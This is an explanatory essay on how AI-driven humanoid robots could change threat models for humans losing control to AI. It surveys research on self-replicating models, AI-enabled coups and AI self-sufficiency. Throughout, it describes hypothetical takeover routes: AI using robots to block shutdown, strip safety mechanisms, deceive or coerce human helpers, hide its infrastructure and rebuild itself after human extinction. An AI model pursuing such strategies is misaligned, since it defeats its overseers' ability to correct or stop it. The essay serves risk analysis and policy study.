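# How general-purpose humanoid robots change threat models for loss of control to AI

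## What loss of control means and why robots bear on it

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Governments commissioned the report, a scientific review, at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Researchers who study this danger write threat models, which are explicit accounts of who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and what each step requires. Many of these threat models cover only software, typically an AI model in a data centre that can write code and send messages but cannot physically lift or unplug anything.

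A humanoid robot has arms and a roughly human shape, moves on legs or wheels, and is designed to work in places made for people. It is one kind of general-purpose robot, a machine that people can give many tasks without rebuilding or reprogramming it for each. The newest of these robots run on foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. Agility Robotics reports that its humanoid, Digit, has moved more than 100,000 storage bins in customers' operations. If such robots become common, AI systems could take some of the steps that only people take in current threat models.

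### The definition and the dispute over likelihood

Under the definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), regaining control has to be "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower bar, covering people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). A warehouse robot that ignores a stop command until someone pulls out its battery would arguably meet the European wording but would fall far short of the international one.

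Experts differ widely on how likely severe loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues report that some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The disagreement is about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them.

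Experiments have not settled how plausible loss of control is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". That grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. It is based on models available up to mid-2025, which newer models have since overtaken. By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) described behaviour that undermines control as both a major practical obstacle to safety testing and an early warning of loss of control.

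Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: an AI system has the capabilities to undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. Robots bear most directly on opportunity, which depends partly on access, meaning the channels through which a system can affect the world. Their examples of access are all digital (internet connections, cloud computing, chat with users, and calls to other software). A robot adds a physical channel. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) uses the term "embodiment gain" for the capability a model gains when someone connects it to sensors and actuators (motors and other parts with which a machine moves itself or other things). This can change a model's risk profile without any change to its training.

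### Three claims inside "AI has no body"

People often answer worries about loss of control by pointing out that AI has no body. The reply bundles together three separate claims:

- AI needs people to act for it in the physical world.
- AI needs people to keep its chips and power supply running.
- AI cannot stop people from switching it off.

Robots most plainly threaten the claim about acting. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, the founding paper of the Physical AI Safety Institute, a nonprofit set up in 2026, describes the need to persuade a human as a bottleneck for any AI system whose goals require physical harm. Its example is a pending lawsuit over Google's Gemini chatbot, which allegedly directed a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport to stage an accident involving a truck. He gave up waiting for the truck and went home. With a capable robot in his place, the plan would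 not have depended on his patience or willingness. The institute concedes, though, that frontier AI systems could currently get people to do physical tasks more easily than they could do them with a robot.

Keeping AI running for years is much more demanding than moving a box, which takes one machine in one building. Upkeep requires spare parts, electricity, cooling, chip factories and everything that supplies them, so a robot could be good enough to replace a human accomplice long before robots could replace an industrial workforce. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who founded the research group Convergent Robotics, treat robots that build and maintain other robots as the extreme case.

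A program that copies itself to other computers is hard to switch off even without robots. Bengio and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers. Robots could make switching off an AI harder in two more ways. A robot near a power switch or a server could physically block a person trying to reach it. The robots themselves would also have to be switched off, and they would be spread across many places. Alt and colleagues add that a robot with access to its own hardware might be able to remove its built-in safety mechanisms.

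Any one of the three claims could be false while the other two are true. An AI system with a few hijacked robots might do serious damage and still stop working within months for lack of maintenance. An AI system with no robots might be hard to shut down because people depend on it.

### How a foundation model controls a humanoid

Suppose a warehouse worker tells a humanoid to move a box from a pallet to a shelf. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on robots run by foundation models, models the process that follows as a chain of functions. A planner computes a plan, *p* = G(*u*, *o*), from the instruction *u* and the observations so far, *o*. A policy turns the observations and the plan into an action, *a* = Π(*o*, *p*). A motion controller combines the action with the robot's current state *x* to produce motor commands, *c* = K(*a*, *x*). The hardware carries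 out these commands, which changes the state, and the sensors supply new observations for the next round.

The planner is usually a language model, often one that also takes in images. To move the box, it might list these steps: walk to the pallet, grip the box, carry it to the shelf, set it down. In the robot models that Google DeepMind (2026) released in July, the planner is Gemini Robotics ER 2, which can track its own progress on a live video feed, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains that many humanoids pair such a planner with a second model that handles movement.

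That second model is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction ("grip the box") and outputs a stream of numbers that specify the robot's movements. Developers commonly make one by further training a model already trained on images and text, using recordings of people steering a robot through tasks. In *CLIFT* (2026), an experiment with a version of Gemini Robotics on a humanoid, the numbers are target angles for the arm and hand joints, plus a walking velocity and a heading. The model produces them in chunks that each cover 1.6 seconds, and computes the next chunk once the robot has carried out the previous one.

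When a two-legged robot carries a box, its weight shifts, and it has to correct its balance many times a second, faster than a large model can run. A smaller program, the whole-body controller, makes these corrections. It takes targets from the model above it, compares them with the actual positions of the joints, and sends commands to the motors. Engineers used to write such controllers by hand but now increasingly train them. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller that was trained on over 1,000 hours of human motion data and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

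A typical whole-body controller receives movement targets and joint positions, but no information about the objects being handled, the people nearby or the purpose of the task. It therefore keeps the robot balanced whether the movement is harmless or harmful. Checks on whether the robot's actions are harmful have to happen at a higher level of the control system or outside it.

Some designs drop the vision-language-action model. In *HITCH* (November 2026), a general vision-language model operates a humanoid by issuing calls that set the body, hands, walking and gaze. Other software turns each call into a whole-body movement, a controller follows that movement at 50 steps a second, and the model receives a new observation. Only months earlier, the Physical AI Safety Institute had written that developers were not using language models to control robots directly, because the results were poor.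 Where the newer design works, advances in general AI models can improve robots without years of robot-specific training.

### On board or on a server

Those stages need not run in the same place. In *TANGO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid walked through cluttered rooms, following instructions phrased as a person might say them. The robot streamed camera images over a network to a server, where a vision-language-action model computed a new chunk of movement every half second. A small computer on the robot ran the balance controller at about 200 steps a second. *FRoM-W1* (2026) uses a similar split, with a workstation connected wirelessly to the robot. Figure's *Helix* instead runs its vision-language model on the robot, seven to nine times a second. Google DeepMind offers both arrangements, with a planner that developers access through its cloud services and a separate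 model, On-Device 2, that runs on the robot.

When the large model runs on a server, whoever runs the server can cut the robot off from it. The robot can then finish at most its current chunk of movement before it stands still, sits down or falls back on a simpler program, depending on how its designers set it up. One action at the server can disconnect every robot that depends on it. When the model runs on the robot itself, cutting the network changes little. Somebody has to send a stop command that the robot's software still obeys, or switch the machine off in person. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down or reconfiguring a deployed fleet may require physical intervention across many warehouses, hospitals and homes, which limits how fast anyone can do it.

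Cutting the power is a crude way to stop a two-legged humanoid, because the robot loses its balance and falls with whatever it is carrying. A safe stop usually requires the lowest layer of the software to keep running while the layers above it halt.

Commercial pressure favours running AI models on the robot's own computer. The Physical AI Safety Institute cites delay and dropped connections, and notes that self-driving cars already carry their own computers for these reasons. It expects this shift to make models harder to secure, since a company can monitor and refuse requests to a model on its own servers but has less control over a copy inside a customer's machine. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) argue that the worst case for national security is a robot that combines mobility, dexterous hands and enough on-board computing to run a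 very capable AI model. They argue that a robot without that computing power is probably less useful to an attacker who relies on such a model.

Relying on servers also creates risks. Alt and colleagues acknowledge that a permanent connection gives intruders a way in and threatens privacy. If an operator can halt a thousand robots at once over that connection, someone else could use it to command them.

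### Teleoperation, fleets and updates

A person can also control a humanoid from a distance, which engineers call teleoperation. The operator often wears a virtual-reality headset, and the robot copies their movements. Developers rely on teleoperation for training data, and *OpenHLM* (2026) found that an interface that let the operator control all the robot's joints worked better than ones that controlled only some.

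SONIC, the balance and movement controller that Li and colleagues used, accepts input from either a human teleoperator or a vision-language-action model, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). A human can therefore take over when a model fails, but bystanders may learn little from a robot's movements about who or what is directing it.

Robots of one make usually work in a fleet, a set of robots that share a maker or operator, software and a channel for updates. Agility's cloud platform, Arc, lets customers deploy and manage a fleet of its Digit robots. An analysis in the Innovation & Infrastructure Review describes Boston Dynamics' equivalent, Orbit, as software that gathers data from all of the company's deployment sites into central dashboards. A maker can remotely update the software on every robot in a fleet, including the model that directs the robot.

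For a threat model, the robots' shared software may matter more than their number. An AI system that needed a thousand human helpers would have to persuade each of them, and any of them might refuse or call the police. A thousand robots running one model are likely to share its faults, and one bad update could reach them all. Vermeer and colleagues describe such robots as "one software update or hack away" from misuse. Alt and colleagues apply similar reasoning to coups, which have always depended on individual soldiers cooperating.

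### Three ways to lose control

A misaligned model is one that tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Such a model might act through robots that its operator has already connected it to and authorised it to use, so it would not need to break into them. Security measures against outsiders would do little to prevent this. The risk depends on how the model behaves, what permissions it has and whether someone can stop it.

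In an intrusion, an AI system or a person takes over robots that belong to somebody else. Vermeer and colleagues imagine a hostile state or a rogue AI agent exploiting a weakness common to many robots, and auditors have found serious security flaws in humanoids already on sale. A human hijacker does not strictly cause loss of control as defined above, because that person then controls the robots. Human hijacking still belongs in the threat model because an AI system could exploit the same flaws, and a hijacker who hands the robots to an autonomous AI agent may not be able to recall it.

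In the slowest route, people hand over physical work until they can no longer take it back, without any hostile act. Alt and colleagues call this "physical gradual disempowerment". Once machines do most of the work in a sector, owners redesign the buildings around them, as has already happened in warehouses and ports, and workers lose the practical knowledge they would need to run or repair the process themselves. Alt and colleagues compare this to city planners today, who are struggling to reverse decades of building around cars. Bengio and colleagues class the broader pattern, in which reliance on AI erodes human control, as passive loss of control and treat it separately from the active kind. Uuk and colleagues exclude passive loss of control, so their grade of "weakly plausible" does not apply to this route.

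The routes can also reinforce one another. In the RAND paper's scenario, hijacked robots carry out a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, and recovery depends on trained people to repair the damage and restore services. Vermeer and colleagues warn that these people might be scarce if robots had already taken over much of their work.

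## Whether an AI needs a body to take control

People who doubt that AI could take control of a society often argue that software without actuators cannot overpower anyone, occupy a building, arrest a minister or guard the power station that supplies it. *Memetic Judo #2*, an online essay that collects answers to this objection, gives a typical version, in which a strong AI has very few ways to affect the real world as long as nobody puts it inside robot bodies, and would probably not turn against people while it depends on them for servers and electricity.

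One version of the argument that an AI needs a body to take control holds that an AI without one may be unable to win a fight with people, and that an AI that needs people to keep it running has a reason not to start one. Capable robots would weaken both claims. They would give the AI a means of using force, and once they could do the work of keeping it running, harming people would no longer put the AI's own operation at risk.

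### Acting through people and connected machines

Holden Karnofsky answers the objection that an AI would need a body to take control in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems with roughly human abilities are working together to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether they could succeed. In his scenario, the systems have no bodies but can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer.

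Much of Karnofsky's case rests on how many copies of an AI could run at once. Adapting figures from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that human-level AI arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ computing operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run copies for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds in total, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run some 300 million copies for a year each. The inputs are rough, but even if the estimate were 100 times too high, the copies would still outnumber the US armed forces and their reserves.

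A population of that size could earn money by trading or doing research, and could recruit human helpers through pay, deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later. The helpers could rent servers and buy property, which would give the AI systems what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". The authorities might not notice it, because its legal owners would be people. The systems might also stay on their developer's servers and pretend to do ordinary work. If armed forces had already given AI control of drones and other equipment, the systems could perhaps defend a site themselves or bargain with a government for protection.

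Karnofsky compares AI systems without bodies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who set out to bring down civilisation using only the internet. The comparison fits persuasion, theft and trade, which need only a connection, better than it fits survival. People on another planet would have their own food and power, whereas AI systems run on hardware that people on Earth own, supply and repair. Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to unplug servers would make a takeover harder, but he expects a large population of AI systems to find a way around this.

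At a later stage of Karnofsky's account, the AI systems' headquarters builds factories, robots and drones, or its human partners manufacture robots that the AI systems can secretly control. He therefore argues that an AI could begin a takeover without a body, but not that it could finish one without machines.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks readers to imagine a country of AI geniuses that can take ten cognitive actions for every one that people take. He calls their lack of physical bodies the "best possible counterargument" to his worry about such a country. He answers that the geniuses could speed up robotics research, build their own fleet of robots, or take control of existing ones such as self-driving cars. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of the essay, a hostile AI country could do this even if it failed to get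 people to do its bidding.

How much robots add to the danger depends on how much an AI could do with human helpers. If it could recruit as many as it liked, robots would mostly save it time and money, but if most people refused or called the police, robots would let it take steps that it otherwise could not. Karnofsky gives examples of how recruitment might work but doesn't estimate how many people would agree. Without that estimate, nobody can say how much robots would add to what an AI could do through people.

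Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a robot body gives an AI more options, but that an AI can have serious effects without one. They treat a body as one channel of influence alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. They cite experiments from 2023 in which language models chose and used software tools, but caution that these do not show that a model could reliably run critical infrastructure. AI agents have become far more capable since then.

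All these replies concern future systems. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios says AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Robots would mainly help with gaining access and resisting shutdown, while the other abilities depend mostly on the model.

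### Giving a body to a finished model

A developer who trains a model as software cannot know whether somebody will later connect it to a robot. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares the embodiment gain from such a connection with other improvements people can make after training, such as giving a model more time to compute, software tools or restricted data. These improvements often cost far less than training a frontier model, so many more people can make them.

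This is a problem for safety testing, much of which developers do before release and on the model alone. A model that occasionally invents facts, or that users can talk into breaking its rules, produces bad text in a chat window but may injure someone when it controls a robot. A test that covers only text could therefore miss much of the risk. Goemans and colleagues argue that several companies in the supply chain would have to coordinate to manage that risk.

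They list embodiment among the gains that may become prominent in future but do not estimate how large the gain would be. They also accept that the underlying model may remain the main limit on performance, since a robot body does not fix poor planning. HITCH, the design in which a general vision-language model operates a humanoid through software calls, shows how embodiment can produce a gain when the model already plans well.

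### What an AI would need to cause extinction

Michael Vermeer, the first author of RAND's paper on robots, also led a RAND study of whether AI could kill every human. He describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They did not consider whether an AI would try to do this. The test was very strict because a catastrophe with survivors did not count. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

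The team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. They judged that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched every nuclear warhead in the world. They could not rule out extinction through engineered disease or through extreme warming from powerful industrial gases, though either would be immensely difficult to bring about. An AI would need four things, and the team concluded that it would fail if it lacked any of them:

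- an aim to cause human extinction
- control of the key physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

Robots can only change what happens if an AI already has the aim. The probability that an AI meets all four requirements is P(*A*) × P(*R* | *A*), where *A* is having the aim and *R* is meeting the other three. More and better robots could raise P(*R* | *A*), but the product can never exceed P(*A*). Someone who is sure that no AI will ever have the aim therefore has no reason to fear extinction more as robots multiply. But they would also have to be sure that no person will give the aim to an obedient system.

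Robots have their most direct effect on the control of physical systems. According to The Sociable's report on the full RAND study, an AI could act physically with human assistance or through "generally capable robotics". Robots could do the manual work of a plant's staff, but an AI would still need another way to obtain the codes and approvals that protect the most dangerous systems.

An AI with robots would need fewer human accomplices, so fewer people could report it, but the robots themselves would be hard to hide. They take up space, use electricity and need deliveries of parts, and their owners are likely to notice when they stop doing their jobs. Concealment would be easiest where robots already work around the clock, such as in a warehouse, where one more machine moving at night would not stand out.

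Robots matter most for keeping an AI running without people. An AI that killed its maintenance workers would lose its power supply and then its hardware unless machines could take over the work. Cotra calls a system of AI and machines that could do this "self-sufficient AI". Vermeer notes that an AI would need such machines before the last people died, since it would have to take further action after society had begun to collapse.

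### Taking control without killing everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on AI and other threats to human survival, objected that RAND had set the wrong test, because those who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. It cited the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of about 9 million. The Netherlands then surrendered. On this view, an AI would only need to show enough strength to end resistance, and could take as long as it liked to kill people afterwards if it wanted them dead.

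The Observatory also criticised the choice of three threats, since an AI more capable than the analysts might find a method they had not considered. It disputed the importance of robots too, arguing that an AI could hire or persuade people to do physical work.

The RAND team deliberately chose to study extinction, so the objection does not affect their calculations. It does show that even if killing everyone is very hard, taking control may not be. The Dutch example has a weakness, though. The bombing could end resistance because a German army was already in the country and able to occupy it. An AI that frightened a government into surrender would still need people or machines to enforce its orders.

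Robots matter for different reasons if the test is control rather than extinction. An AI that left people alive would not need machines to replace all of them, because a conquered population can keep repairing power stations. It would need to make people work by paying, deceiving or threatening them, and robots would help most with the threats. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over their future but may remain alive and even prosperous.

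### Hijacked robots as insiders

In security, an insider is someone who misuses legitimate access to a place or system. Vermeer and colleagues, in the RAND paper on robots, apply the idea to robots that an attacker has taken over. A robot that cleans an office or helps in a hospital is already past the doors that would stop a stranger. Their analysis covers robots that people have bought and let in, and excludes ordinary warfare in which a state sends its own robots against an enemy.

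They sort the resulting threats by who uses the robots and how much harm follows, as this condensed version of their table shows.

| Who uses the robots | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Threats to leaders, staff and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency of people, AI and robots | General warfare |
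| Organised groups | Threats to opposing groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
| Individuals | Stalking and extortion | Isolated assaults | A mass-casualty event | None listed |

An individual might hijack a robot partly because it would let them commit a crime with less risk of being injured or identified. States and organised groups could act on a larger scale. The table has no row for an AI acting by itself, but in the text Vermeer and colleagues say that misaligned AI, like hostile states, could coordinate attacks across a country. If an owner had already put an AI in charge of a robot, that AI would be an insider wherever the robot worked.

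The paper claims that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". This is more convincing as a description of a possible future than of the robots it counts. The count combines market data and projections for self-driving vehicles, drones and autonomous mobile robots, the wheeled machines that move goods around warehouses. Few of these have hands. A software update can change what a robot does with its body, but it cannot add an arm or a faster computer. An update from one maker also reaches only that maker's robots, so an attacker who wanted millions would need either a flaw that many makes share or a long series of separate break-ins.

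Vermeer and colleagues also compare the projected number of robots and AI users with the US federal workforce, civilian and military, and warn that they will vastly outnumber the officials responsible for public safety. The count exaggerates the imbalance because it treats a delivery drone and a soldier as equal. The comparison is more useful as a warning about inspection, because officials who cannot examine every machine have to rely on manufacturers to keep them secure.

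The risk therefore also depends on who makes the robots. Many leading humanoid companies are Chinese, and the paper warns that if they came to dominate the American market, China could gain insiders on a large scale for espionage or sabotage. It presents no evidence that any of these companies has used its robots this way. The paper also argues that the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings, and that established security practices could reduce the risks if companies applied them properly. Its proposed regulations focus on the most capable robots and the most sensitive places.

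### Workers and soldiers who can refuse

Human followers can disobey. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators need soldiers to use force, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people may refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell somebody about it. In stable democracies, soldiers tend to stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same, which discourages coup attempts. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders and probably prevented something worse.

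Robot soldiers could remove that check. A coup does not require a fully automated army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could stop other forces from intervening. Forethought describes four ways in which somebody might obtain robotic forces for a coup:

- The military might build robots to obey one leader above the law.
- A developer might give them a hidden loyalty that testers fail to find.
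- An attacker might hack them.
- A small group might secretly build a force of its own.

Of the four scenarios, only a secret build-up could happen before armed forces had deployed autonomous systems themselves. All four assume AI far more capable than the systems of 2025.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) extends the argument from coups to ordinary government. Binder argues that rulers have had to take account of citizens because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers funded by oil need their citizens less and often ignore them. Binder warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Even without a coup, citizens could lose much of their influence over a government that no longer depended on their work.

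An AI seeking control would face the same check as a human ruler as long as it relied on human guards, technicians and drivers, who could go on strike or switch sides. If robots did those jobs, its enemies would have to defeat the robots or the software that ran them.

Part of the check that people place on a government by refusing orders could disappear without robots. Officials who process permits, watch for dissent or draft orders mostly work at computers, and a government could replace many of them with software. Forethought expects loyal AI systems in government to help a leader with surveillance, censorship and propaganda even if the army stays human. With robots, a government could also replace people who do physical work, such as soldiers who refuse to shoot or dock workers who refuse to unload a ship.

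One proposed safeguard is law-following AI, which developers would train to obey the law even when a superior orders otherwise. A robot army that reliably refused illegal orders might be a better safeguard than human soldiers, who sometimes obey them. But Forethought points out that the right behaviour would be hard to specify. In a constitutional crisis, courts, parliament and president may disagree about what is legal, and a robot may not know enough to judge. Military AI systems today follow instructions and leave questions of legality to their human operators.

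Allowing robots to refuse their commanders can also conflict with the wider aim of keeping AI under control. A robot that can do this has to act on its own judgement, and if that judgement is faulty or misaligned, it may refuse a lawful order to stand down. A robot that always obeys avoids this problem but will serve whoever gives the orders.

A coup by a person could turn into a loss of control to AI. Forethought considers a leader who seizes power with AI systems that only appear loyal. The coup might succeed for a time, until the systems took power for themselves. By then the leader might have replaced many of the people who could have stopped the systems.

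### What the human shape adds

Machines without a human shape can already do much of what would be useful in an attack or a takeover. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on the risks of AI in physical machines, notes that developers have built AI-controlled drones for lethal use, although fully autonomous military robots were not yet widespread in combat. A drone is faster than a humanoid and can fly over obstacles, and a self-driving lorry can carry far more. Legs and fingers add very little to a machine's ability to commit violence at a distance or block a road.

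Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but, as Binder explains, they lacked control. They could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance at great expense. Simple machines have long done much more when people steer them from a distance, as with the remote manipulators used to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. If AI can provide the same skilled control, machines with quite crude hands may become useful for a wide range of work. In Binder's argument, the most important advance is in software, and it would benefit excavators and cranes as well as humanoids.

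Cars, drones and fixed arms mostly cannot handle ordinary objects in ordinary buildings. Alt and colleagues contrast robots that manipulate things with self-driving cars, whose safety depends mainly on avoiding collisions. A robot that washes dishes or repairs a pump has to touch its surroundings constantly, and it has many more possible tasks and movements than a car. This makes it more useful, but it also makes safe behaviour much harder to specify, because its designers cannot simply make it avoid contact.

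A pair of arms on a wheeled base could do many of the same jobs as a humanoid on a level floor. The human shape helps because it fits the doors, stairs, tools and vehicles that people have already built for themselves. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a set of design principles for humanoids, treats physical design as a matter of fitting human scale and expectations as well as being able to do a task. It also warns that a humanoid may look more capable than it is. People may therefore trust it with work, or with access to a building, that it cannot handle safely.

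This advantage may be temporary. Binder expects factories to change once machines do the work, with tools mounted directly on robotic arms instead of shaped for fingers. Humanoids would matter mainly during the transition, while most workplaces still suit people. That period could be important for loss of control, because an AI with humanoids could use existing buildings and equipment without rebuilding them first.

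The other difference is how easily somebody can redirect the machines. Vermeer and colleagues observe that a hacked Roomba robot vacuum can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. Nobody can turn a million welding arms into guards or nurses by changing their software, because they are bolted to factory floors. A million capable humanoids, bought for housework and warehouse jobs, could in principle switch to other tasks in the time it takes to install an update. Counts that mix humanoids with cars and drones hide this difference.

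A general-purpose body matters especially for maintaining the hardware that AI runs on. Replacing a failed part in a data centre can require walking down an aisle, opening a cabinet, unplugging cables and sliding out a heavy unit without damaging the ones next to it. A car, a drone or a robot arm bolted to the floor of another building cannot do that.

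## How many people AI systems need to keep running

People do many physical jobs to keep AI systems running. They replace servers, operate power plants, repair the grid, mine raw materials and make chips. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that nobody can wire, cool or commission a data centre without electricians, pipefitters, welders and labourers. Globaia's online atlas of the physical supply chain behind AI maps 109 stages in 15 countries. At 32 of them, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

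### Why killing everyone would be self-defeating

An AI that killed all of these people would probably destroy itself too, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts notes that power plants need operators and a steady supply of spare parts. The graphics processors that run AI models last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in history. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship.

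The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in an early essay for his newsletter, Understanding AI, that few if any robots had the agility and dexterity to fix power lines or underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers.

A sufficiently intelligent AI might learn to do all of this work itself, but AI Impacts argues that it could not be sure of its skills without testing them, and that people would notice it practising chip manufacture or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. Robot hands as good as human ones would reduce the AI's risk but not remove it, because even people with good hands have to learn a trade. The AI could also try to persuade or enslave skilled people, but it would need all the relevant specialists, who live in many countries. AI Impacts thinks this would be much harder than winning over a small group that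 the AI could choose.

The argument depends on the AI having long-term goals and so needing to survive. AI Impacts accepts that an AI might not have such goals, but argues that it would then have less reason to seize resources and kill everyone. Even so, some people commit murder-suicide, and an AI could do something comparable. It could also overestimate its abilities and find out too late that it could not run a power station.

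Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first, according to a review in The Spectator of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long it would need them. One reader of the AI Impacts article complained that it overstated the difficulties because it never considered how an AI might try to solve them.

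### Whether a few robots could rebuild the rest

Some people who write about AI risk think an AI could survive with very little equipment. In their scenario, everyone has died, and an AI as able as a brilliant scientist runs on a single chip powered by a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots search abandoned buildings for parts. Each chip and panel they find can run another copy of the AI, and each robot they assemble speeds up the search. If every robot built one more per round, two robots would become more than a million after 19 rounds.

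The collapse of the grid would not stop this AI, because it would run on rooftop solar panels, which typically last 25 to 30 years. The short life of chips would also matter less to a small population of AI systems than to a large one. An AI that ran on 1,000 chips and recovered a million working ones would have enough for a thousand sets, although some would deteriorate in storage.

Critics object that scavenging parts is very different from making them. A robot assembled from old car parts would probably be less precise and less reliable than the robot that built it, and the work would wear out the original. If each round produced worse robots, growth could stop long before the robots could make motors, let alone chips. Defenders of the scenario reply that companies designed today's supply chains to be cheap at large scale, and that simpler methods exist. For example, an AI could draw chip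 patterns with electron beams. This is much slower and more expensive than the usual method but probably needs less sophisticated machines.

The two sides also disagree about how much computing power the AI would need. If one chip of the kind found in a self-driving car could control a robot, abandoned chips would be enough to control many robots. If each robot needed thousands of high-end processors, the AI could run out of them before it learned to make more.

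All of this rests on thought experiments, and even on a favourable reading the AI would be taking a large risk. With only two robots, a fall or a broken motor could end the project. Starting with a thousand robots from one factory would be much safer for the AI, and starting in a world where robots already maintained power stations would be safer still. The AI would therefore have good reason to wait if it could, although people might discover its intentions or replace it in the meantime.

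### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, proposes a milestone for the end of this dependence. It would be reached when a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, robots and industry behind them, could keep making copies of itself until it approached hard physical limits, even if every human suddenly died. Cotra offers this as a more concrete target for forecasts than "artificial general intelligence", a term whose meaning people dispute.

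The AI systems would first have to avoid losing electrical power. With hardware like today's, they would need large numbers of robots to maintain and eventually replace power stations, chips and data centers.

They would then have to multiply. Cotra suggests they might begin by making their software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, they would need more hardware. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power sources.

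If growth continued, the systems would also run short of some materials and have to find substitutes. They might have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra thinks solving these problems would eventually require science and technology far beyond anything people have developed.

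These abilities alone would not make an AI self-sufficient. Suppose an AI could run every part of a power station through robots, but people still did the building and repairs. If those people died, the AI might not be able to make the robots and get them into position in time to save the grid. Self-sufficiency therefore depends on deployment as well as capability, which Cotra considers an advantage of her definition. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate quickly once they can, with regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks adding a couple of years at most. She expects this because the industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology, and because AI companies could take over suppliers that moved too slowly.

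If she is right, an AI would not have to build its industrial base in secret. Lee has argued that a hostile AI could not hide such a project. In a reply to readers of his essay, he imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers trying to build a robot army. Large factories need permits, local officials would want to meet the chief executive, and some workers would report what they were making. Building on a remote island would first require ports and airports. These obstacles would do little to stop companies that openly automate mines and factories for profit.

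AI systems' dependence on people could also shrink gradually. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) considers an AI that builds up a mostly automated industry in space. The AI would still benefit from Earth's factories, energy and scientific equipment for much of the build-up, but it would need them less as its own industry grew. On Earth, Cotra expects a period when robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining workers are replaceable.

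### The forecasts of Cotra and Lee

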